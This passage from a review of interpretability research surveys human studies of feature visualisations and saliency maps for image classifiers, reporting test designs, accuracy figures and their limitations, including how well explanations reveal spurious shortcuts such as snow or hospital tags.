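Larger networks could be easier to understand, because with more filters, each filter might need to respond to fewer patterns. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by applying the forced-choice test to nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs, but two from 400 million captioned images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, which were filters in the convolutional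 networks and neurons in the transformers.

With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. People scored lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. They helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs helped far more even for the adversarially trained network.

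The most important result came from a slightly harder test. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference pictures but took the test photographs from less extreme parts of the ranking, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph there still activates the filter more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. With photographs as references, accuracy fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and filters that were easy in the original test were not necessarily easy in the harder versions.

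Geirhos and colleagues had proved that, in the worst case, a filter's extreme responses reveal little about its other responses. The harder test suggests this is also a practical problem with trained networks.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair, because a filter might respond strongly to one kind of picture and moderately to another. They found that the distribution of responses had a single smooth peak, with no second peak among the strongest responses. This makes an abrupt change in behaviour less likely, but a polysemantic filter, which responds to several kinds of picture, could still produce a single peak.

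### A score without participants

Testing every unit of a network with people is very expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program trained to judge how alike two pictures look to people. Write q⁺ for the test photograph that activates the unit strongly and q⁻ for the one that activates it weakly. Let s(q, strong) be the average similarity between a test photograph and the strong reference pictures, and s(q, weak) its average similarity to the weak ones. The estimated chance of a correct answer is then

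```
p = σ( a × { [s(q⁺, strong) − s(q⁺, weak)]
           − [s(q⁻, strong) − s(q⁻, weak)] } )
```

The function σ converts any number into a probability and gives 0.5 for zero. The researchers fitted the constant a to people's results on 5% of the units. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test photographs.

The score predicts people's accuracy on the forced-choice test very well. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.98 across the networks in the 2023 study and 0.80 across single units, where noise in people's answers would have limited even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to pick new units from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that should be very easy or very hard, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

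With no participants to pay, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of between −0.5 and −0.6. As one ResNet-50 trained, its average rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then declined. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple detectors of colour and shape, which people find easy to understand, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

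The same ResNet-50 scored above chance before it had been trained. Its units seemed to depend strongly on colour, so a unit's reference pictures could share a colour with the right test photograph. People might well predict such a unit's responses even though an untrained network has not learned to recognise anything, so high predictability is not evidence that a filter does anything useful.

Zimmermann and colleagues warn that researchers who optimise networks for this score may get networks that score highly but are still obscure. The formula contains one way for this to happen. Its terms can be rearranged as

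```
[s(q⁺, strong) − s(q⁻, strong)] + [s(q⁻, weak) − s(q⁺, weak)]
```

When both test photographs have a similarity of 0.4 to the strong pictures, the first bracket is zero. If q⁻ has a similarity of 0.7 to the weak pictures and q⁺ only 0.3, the second bracket is 0.4, and the score rises above chance. The program then gets the right answer by comparing the photographs with the weak pictures, and people can do the same.

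### Filters compared with concept directions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin and colleagues noticed this problem in their own trials. In one trial, the weak pictures made it obvious that the filter was not a monkey detector, so a participant could reject the monkey and choose the other photograph. It was much harder to tell what the strong pictures had in common.

They used the test to compare single filters with concept directions in ResNet-50 and VGG-16. For each of 80 filters per network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used CRAFT to find ten directions in the activations of the filter's layer. They then paired each filter with the direction that was most often the strongest in its photographs.

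They then made elimination harder by choosing weakly activating photographs with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones, or closely related labels. If the strongly activating photographs show trams, some of the weakly activating ones should too, and the participant has to find another difference between them.

| Experiment | Single filters | Concept directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
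| ResNet-50, labels matched | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, labels matched | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Colin and colleagues recruited 481 people for the three experiments, and 392 passed the attention checks. In each experiment, people did significantly better with concept directions than with single filters. They also found concept directions easier in deeper layers, but for single filters the relationship with depth was weak and not significant.

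The choice of unit changed the comparison between the networks. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were not significantly different with single filters, but ResNet-50 was ahead by 3.6 points with concept directions. On the automatic score for single units, VGG-16 had been slightly ahead, at 89.3% against 87.4%. Colin and colleagues attribute the change to ResNet-50's concept directions being spread more widely over its filters.

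The clearer directions influenced the class score about as much as their partner filters in ResNet-50, and slightly more in VGG-16. Colin and colleagues estimated this influence from each unit's activation and the gradient.

However, each direction replaces only part of a filter. For a filter that responds to cats, foxes and cars, the chosen direction might cover only the cats, and pictures of cats are easier to group than pictures of all three. A person would need several directions to learn everything the filter responds to, and the test doesn't count that extra work. Colin and colleagues also checked the trials by hand and concluded that matching the labels had only partly prevented elimination.

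Sparse autoencoders, another source of concept directions, raised the automatic score from 0.854 to as much as 0.922 in one layer of a ResNet-50, but gave no clear benefit in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912.

### How far elimination inflates the scores

To measure the effect of elimination, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the original test but replaced the strongly activating photographs with almost useless ones, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activated the unit. Participants could still see the weakly activating ones. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, they should have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

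In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on the ResNet and 80% on the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer, which puts the transformer ahead. Colin and colleagues conclude that raw scores are not comparable between networks.

The reversal itself depends on how one corrects for elimination. Another reasonable assumption is that people recognise the pattern in some share r of the trials and rely on elimination in the rest, where they are right at the baseline rate b:

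```
accuracy = r + (1 − r) × b
```

For the ResNet, r is (83 − 60)/(100 − 60), or 58%. For the transformer, it is (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6), or 57%. The two networks are practically equal after this correction, so the ResNet's original three-point lead was not good evidence that it was easier to understand. The new baselines don't show that the transformer is easier either.

### Pointing and describing

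Colin and colleagues then replaced the forced choice with two tests that have no wrong alternative to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text. All four foundation models are about the size of ViT-B, so ViT-B is the fairest model to compare them with.

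The units were features that a sparse autoencoder found in each network's last layer. Colin and colleagues took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selected the three features that contributed most to how the network classified it. This gave 1,677 trials per network, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features.

For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and RISE heatmaps showing where the feature responded in each photograph. In the pointing test, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the describing test, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

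A click's score depends on how the heatmap value at that point ranks among the values of all pixels in the new photograph. A click on the lowest value scores 0, one on the average value scores 0.5, and one on the highest scores 1. If the average lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 because it is halfway between the average and the top, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

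Random clicks on this heatmap would score 0.40 on average, rather than the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues intended as chance for every feature, because most of the picture lies below the average value. This makes the test slightly harsher on features whose response is concentrated in a small spot.

They measured the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the similarity, according to CLIP, between a description and crops of the nine photographs around the strongest response. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table gives the median for each network, with pointing scores multiplied by 100. The ImageNet accuracies come from a short paper on the pointing test by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

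| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0% |

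The results cover about 13,400 responses from 377 people. All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Unrelated descriptions and pictures already score 0.19 on plausibility, and the highest score for any description was about 0.35, so the small differences in plausibility are more meaningful than they look.

CLIP is an odd choice for scoring the descriptions because it is also one of the networks under test. Colin and colleagues therefore scored them again with six other image-and-text models. ViT-B stayed ahead of all four foundation models with each of the six, and SigLIP stayed last even when it was used for the scoring.

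### A heatmap as the answer key

The pointing test counts a click as right if it agrees with a RISE heatmap. RISE works by hiding parts of the image, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as other methods that do this. A participant could correctly identify what a feature responds to and still lose points because the heatmap is wrong.

Colin and colleagues checked this by scoring the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, HSIC. All the scores fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B was still first, at 73.8, so its lead over the foundation models doesn't depend on RISE. Other parts of the ranking do depend on the method, since ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place. Like RISE, HSIC alters the image, so the two methods may share some errors.

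The features depend on the autoencoder's training run. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network, only about half of the features from CLIP and DINOv3 had a close match in it, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Excluding unmatched features changed each network's pointing score by at most 3.3 points.

The pointing test also lacks the second term of the usefulness formula, because Colin and colleagues calculated the chance level instead of asking people to click without seeing an explanation. Someone who always clicked on the main object might do quite well, just as the main-object rule did in the occlusion test. The scores are therefore better for comparing networks than for judging how much people learned from the pictures.

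### Confidence is a poor guide

People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, with an average of 3.68 out of 5, but their descriptions matched each other less well than those for any of the other five networks. The descriptions were also the second least plausible. DINOv2 had the lowest pointing score with RISE and the second lowest with HSIC.

People were on average only 0.3 points more confident with DINOv2, but they could not tell from their confidence that they were wrong. Researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a good example of interpretability, and a researcher who judged features by how easily a name came to mind could make the same mistake.

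Confidence can track accuracy. In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people were both more confident and more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images. But they disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and four participants said their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought.

### Locality and accuracy

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the networks that might explain the differences. The best predictor was locality, or how concentrated a feature's response is in a small part of the image. To measure it, they took the formula that the earlier study of concept directions had applied to filter weights and applied it to the heatmap's pixels. A value of 1 means the whole response is on one pixel, and 0 means it is spread evenly.

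Across the six networks, locality correlated with pointing (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This may be because the heatmaps direct people to a dog's ear when a feature responds only to the ear, but when it responds to half the picture, people have to guess what the different areas have in common.

The relationship with pointing is partly built in, because RISE heatmaps are used to measure locality, to make part of the explanation and to determine the correct answers. The relationship with plausibility is harder to dismiss because, although that measure used crops chosen with RISE, using whole photographs instead ranked the networks in much the same order.

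In the 2023 study, however, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how well people did on a unit and either whether its activation had a clear local peak or how rarely it was active. That study used forced-choice tests to compare individual filters and neurons, while the later one compared averages for whole networks. Locality may distinguish one network from another without predicting which of a network's features people will understand.

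Similarity to human judgement also seemed to matter, but only for broad comparisons, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. Networks that matched people's answers to such questions more closely tended to have higher pointing scores. The correlation was 0.84 on one dataset and 0.71 on another, but the second was not significant. Matching people on fine distinctions, such as those between two species of butterfly, made no clear difference. With only six networks, Colin and colleagues can't separate the effect of broad similarity from that of locality.

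They found no significant link between interpretability and performance in classifying images, outlining objects or grouping the parts of an object. The correlation between pointing and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48. They conclude that interpretability and performance are largely independent, but six networks are too few to establish that. Using the networks' ranks in the table instead of their scores gives a correlation of about −0.75, which is still not significant. The automatic score, with 835 networks, did show a moderate tendency for more accurate networks to be harder to understand.

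DINOv3 is the best evidence that networks do not have to trade accuracy for better pointing. It is as accurate as DINOv2 but scored 8.6 points higher on pointing. Its training explicitly encourages local features, which fits the idea that locality helps, but the two networks also differ in other ways, such as image patch size.

### From a filter's response to the network's decision

A person could pass all of these tests and still be unable to predict the network's answers. Suppose two networks have an identical filter that responds to snow, but its response raises the score for "ski resort" in one network and only lowers the score for "beach" in the other. The same pictures would illustrate the filter in both networks, so people would do equally well on both, but removing the filter would have different effects. Sharma makes the same point about sparse autoencoders, arguing that pictures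 that clearly belong together do not show that a feature influences what the model does, and that researchers need to change the feature and observe the result.

Both studies by Colin and colleagues partly address this by checking that their units matter to the class score. In the study of six transformers, every feature was among the three most important for at least one photograph. But Colin and colleagues estimated importance from gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, rather than by removing the features. For the foundation models, the decision also came from a simple classifier that they had trained on top, so a feature's importance could be different in another application.

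The occlusion test comes closest to measuring whether people understand causes, but people had to predict the effect on one filter, not on the network's answer. To test whether filter pictures help people understand decisions, researchers would have to ask people to predict the network's answer with and without the pictures. Fel and colleagues did this with CRAFT's concepts, which helped people in some tasks but not others.

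## What people conclude from highlighted regions

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies to test whether LIME's highlighted superpixels help people notice a shortcut. In the classifier's 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of what the animal looked like.

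"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs that a classifier had labelled as wolf or husky. Eight labels were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

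| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the plain photographs twice, so some of the students might have thought of snow anyway. The shortcut was also easy to find, because snow fills large areas that superpixels fit well and both of the classifier's mistakes were clues to it. The printed codes on scanned documents, which LIME often ranked far down its list, are a much harder shortcut to find.

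### Predicting the network's next answer

A person can name the snow and still be unable to predict what the classifier will do next. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested such predictions with a similar wolf and husky classifier. Participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without seeing any explanation. They did this three times. The usefulness of an explanation is a ratio:

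```
utility = accuracy of people who studied answers and explanations
          -------------------------------------------------------
               accuracy of people who studied only answers
```

Another group studied maps of what stands out in a photograph, made by software that did not use the network. The network got half of its answers wrong in the wolf test, so recognising the animal was not enough to predict the network's answer.

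Colin and colleagues ran two more tests. One used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The other used red foxes and kit foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses. Each test had about 240 participants in eight groups. The table gives the participants' accuracy, averaged over the three rounds. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, and occlusion covers one patch at a time and records the change in the class score.

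| Studied alongside the network's answers | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradients times pixel values | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
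| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

For the wolves, Grad-CAM had a utility of 1.34 (82.5/61.6), and occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. For the leaves, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients led to significant improvements. No method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM had the lowest average there, but the differences between the groups were not significant.

Scores on the deletion test didn't predict which maps would help people. Some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful for the wolves and leaves, so a researcher can't rely on a good deletion score instead of testing people. This result doesn't show that faithful maps are useless, because the deletion test has its own problems with unfamiliar filling.

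*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller benefit on a more ordinary task. In the study, 64 participants predicted whether a VGG-16 would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples, including some of the network's mistakes. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps for the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

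People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups were about equally confident, and their confidence was a poor indicator of understanding, as it was with descriptions of filters.

Even 60.7% is low for this set of photographs. The network reported the animal in ten of the 14, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know these proportions. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%, and they did worse than chance on its mistakes.

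### Mistaking a location for a reason

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. A highlight over a fox's ears, like one over the ferry's windows, doesn't show which property of the ears matters. When both kinds of fox have highlighted ears, the reader learns little about how the network separates them.

To test this, they used a program that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. The more alike the regions looked, the less useful the maps were. This fits their explanation, but there were only three tests, and the pattern depends heavily on how the foxes differ from the other two tests. The lack of "what" information may not be the whole problem, because CRAFT gives people examples of each concept and still didn't help them with red foxes and kit foxes.

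A reader may see a familiar object in a highlighted region when the network is responding to a more general pattern. Alqaraawi and colleagues give an example in which the network correctly recognises a train and the map highlights lines beneath it, which a reader would naturally take to mean that the network detects rails. In another photograph, which the network wrongly labelled "train", the map highlights edges that only resemble rails. The network may therefore respond to any similar arrangement of lines.

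Heatmaps also changed which evidence people considered. When participants with heatmaps listed what the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the features they named could be highlighted on a map, such as ears, legs or an outline. Without heatmaps, the figure was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned colour, background or image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that maps can draw attention away from such general properties. It is unknown whether the maps made people's answers more accurate, because nobody had established which features this network used.

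*Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022) describes a later experiment that put the map next to the photograph people had to judge. The 144 participants guessed, on a five-level scale, how strongly a network had recognised a cat or horse. They were right 17% of the time without a map and 30% with one, compared with 20% expected by chance.

Each of six groups saw a different kind of map, and all six improved. One group's maps came from an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph and has no access to the network. Everyone had already guessed once without a map, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look. A researcher who compared explanations only with no explanation could easily attribute this kind of gain to information about the network.

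The edge detector stopped helping when Alqaraawi used adversarial versions of the photographs, in which the network gave the animals low scores. The best maps for this task came from covering rectangles of several sizes and recording how much the score fell. These maps are fainter when the score is low, so people could estimate the score from the overall strength of the colour without understanding what the network had responded to.

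On the unaltered photographs, people were right 46% of the time when the score was high, but 22% to 23% when it was medium or low. Alqaraawi's explanation is that people answered an easier question, whether they recognised a horse themselves, instead of whether the network would. The pattern of errors fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't directly test how people reached their answers.

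### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People who use a classifier often need to decide whether to accept its answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 people saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the network's confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Half worked with ImageNet's 1,000 categories and half with 120 dog breeds.

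Some groups also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score. Another group saw a salient-object map, which marks what stands out in the photograph without using the ResNet-34. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class whose activations were closest to those of the photograph being classified. The table gives people's accuracy over ordinary and adversarial photographs.

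| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the nearest photographs than with Grad-CAM or the salient-object maps. Unlike a heatmap, the photographs can show how the pictured object differs from the predicted class. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", they showed lorikeets with blue and orange plumage that the bee-eater didn't have. For dogs, people did significantly worse with either extremal perturbation or the nearest photographs than with the label and confidence alone. The nearest photographs often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and most participants couldn't tell the two apart.

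Heatmaps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest by how often such cases occur in ImageNet. A rule that accepted labels above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people shown only the label and confidence and up to 88.8% for people shown heatmaps. But people shown salient-object maps also did better than those shown only the label and confidence. Some of the benefit may therefore come from directing people's attention to the object, or from making them more cautious, since people shown these maps rejected more labels.

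Among 11 researchers with experience of explanation methods, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, and the six who used nearest photographs were right 76.7%. The difference is in the same direction as for the other participants, but these groups are very small.

Nearly 1,000 people took part in the *HIVE* studies (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) of Grad-CAM, BagNets and two networks that compare parts of an image with remembered patches from the training images. In one task, participants saw four possible predictions for a photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names to make it harder to answer from general knowledge. They report only 40% accuracy on such a task, where guessing would give 25%.

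In another task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in the prediction. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. They also wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to *HIVE*'s use of people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which it considers unreliable, and to its hiding numbers that the patch-comparing networks use. Colin and colleagues object that simplifying some explanations for participants makes *HIVE*'s comparison between methods unfair. These objections matter most for the ranking of methods and do less to explain why people had difficulty choosing among four predictions.

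### Is it confirmation bias?

Kim and colleagues found that people accepted explanations for wrong predictions. They attribute people's belief in those predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as support for what one already thinks. Nguyen and colleagues also found that people shown explanations tended to accept more of the network's labels, except when the explanation was a salient-object map.

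Neither result establishes the cause. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. If the maps for a correct and an incorrect label look the same, even an unbiased reader cannot use them to spot the mistake.

One way to separate these explanations is to hide the label until people have interpreted the map, because they can't interpret it as support for a label they don't know. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) does this in a study with 200 participants. They inspect maps for photographs that contain at least two kinds of object, and respond before learning which object the software was set to find.

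Trust ratings can't show which explanation is better. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated statements such as "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification". A high rating is a good result only if the classification is right, because trusting a wrong one is harmful. In medicine, over-reliance can be dangerous. Alqaraawi and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues in which fuller explanations led primary care physicians to rely too much on a diagnostic system.

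### Shortcuts that nobody has named

The students in the husky study saw both pictures that contained the shortcut and the network's mistakes that exposed it, but an engineer checking a new network may have neither. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

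The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs with one of three planted shortcuts: a small tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To test whether a network used the shortcut, they added it to pictures from other classes and counted how many predictions switched to the class associated with it. They called a network normal if fewer than 10% switched and shortcut-reliant if more than 85% did.

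They then compared explanations from networks that relied on a shortcut with explanations from normal networks. The explanations could reveal a visible shortcut if the pictures contained it and the researchers knew what to look for. Blurred backgrounds were harder to detect. When the pictures didn't contain the shortcut, explanations from the two kinds of network were too similar to reveal the problem reliably. Some heatmaps for a normal network also highlighted a tag that the network didn't rely on.

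In the human study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some groups learned about possible shortcuts in advance. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three aids: SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores for named concepts, or the training images that most influenced the prediction.

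None of the aids helped people detect that a network relied on a shortcut if they had not heard about the shortcuts beforehand. Among people who had heard about them, only TCAV helped, and only when the shortcut was visible. TCAV requires someone to name a concept before testing it, so it can only check for shortcuts that someone already suspects.

This doesn't contradict the husky study, because the snow there was visible in the pictures and the classifier's two mistakes suggested that it relied on snow. The students also had to say how the classifier worked rather than whether to recommend it. Together, the two studies suggest that highlighted regions help people most when the shortcut is visible and they already have some reason to suspect it.

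*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score to measure how well they do so. But a score can detect differences between explanations that a person looking at a few of them would miss.

Looking at more pictures may help. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that a single heatmap can look valid only because its picture doesn't contain the shortcut. It describes SpRAy, a method that computes heatmaps for a large collection of pictures and groups similar heatmaps together. If the network uses a tag in a few hundred pictures, their heatmaps may form a separate group, which a person can inspect without going through the whole collection.

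### How the display affects the verdict

People can judge the same map differently depending on how software draws it. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps captured an outlined object. One group saw heatmaps, one saw contour lines, and one saw cut-outs that showed only the pixels above a threshold. On each of 60 trials, participants saw nine versions of one map that differed only in the range of values displayed, and selected every version that fitted the object.

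Participants accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map extended well beyond the object, and 2.4 when it covered only part of it. For the maps that extended too far, the averages were 4.2 with contours, 3.9 with heatmaps and 2.6 with cut-outs. Zhao and colleagues think people use the extra detail in contours and heatmaps to discount the weaker areas, which they can't do with a cut-out.

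This tolerance could lead a reader to accept a map that spreads over both a wolf and the surrounding snow because it covers the wolf, even if the network relied on the snow. However, the participants judged only how well maps fitted objects, so the study doesn't show whether the display changes people's trust in a network or their predictions about it. Zhao and colleagues also used a single colour scale and didn't vary the blur, so the effects of colour scale and blur remain unknown.

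LIME usually highlights five superpixels, and the result resembles a cut-out because each region is either included or left out. In early trials by Alqaraawi and colleagues, most participants preferred LRP's contours to LIME's patches, so the main study didn't include LIME. A superpixel display might still have helped people make better predictions, even though most participants liked it less.

Alqaraawi's experiment tested six kinds of map. One kind coloured whole parts of the animal, such as the head or legs, according to how much the score changed when software covered that part. These parts work like superpixels with borders drawn by people. Participants with these maps were better than every other group at choosing the part whose removal would lower the score most. The maps practically contained the answer, because Alqaraawi had made them by covering parts. Still, the result suggests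 that people can read region scores well when the question matches what the scores measure. The same maps didn't help people guess the network's scores for adversarial photographs.

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) compares region-based explanations with Grad-CAM by asking 43 people to name the object after seeing a heatmap and a masked image that shows only the highlighted area. Every method reveals the same amount of the image, so none has the advantage of showing more. Like the experiment by Müller and colleagues, this tests whether a person can recognise an object from the selected area. A correct explanation of a network that relies on snow should do badly on such a test, because people can't tell from the snow which animal is in the picture.

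### Human markings as an answer key

Researchers often score a heatmap by its overlap with a box or outline that people drew around the object. As in the malaria comparison, this measures only plausibility. For the husky classifier, a map that wrongly highlighted the animals would score better than one that correctly highlighted the snow. Colin and colleagues point out that the test assumes the network relies on the same features as people do.

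In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants mark the parts of an artwork that they consider relevant to a label such as "Virgin Mary", then rank seven heatmaps by how well each matches their markings. The rankings measure agreement between people and maps, as the study intends, but they can't show which map is faithful to the model.

Overlap with human markings is also a poor predictor of whether a map helps people. Nguyen and colleagues compared three common overlap measures with people's accuracy on 150 correctly classified photographs from each of the ImageNet and dog datasets. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and extremal perturbation on both datasets. People often made the right decision even when the map located the object badly, probably because they could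 see the object for themselves.

A marked region can serve as the correct answer for scoring heatmaps if a separate test has shown that the network relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues could use the hospital tag this way because they had added it to other X-rays and seen the network's answers change.
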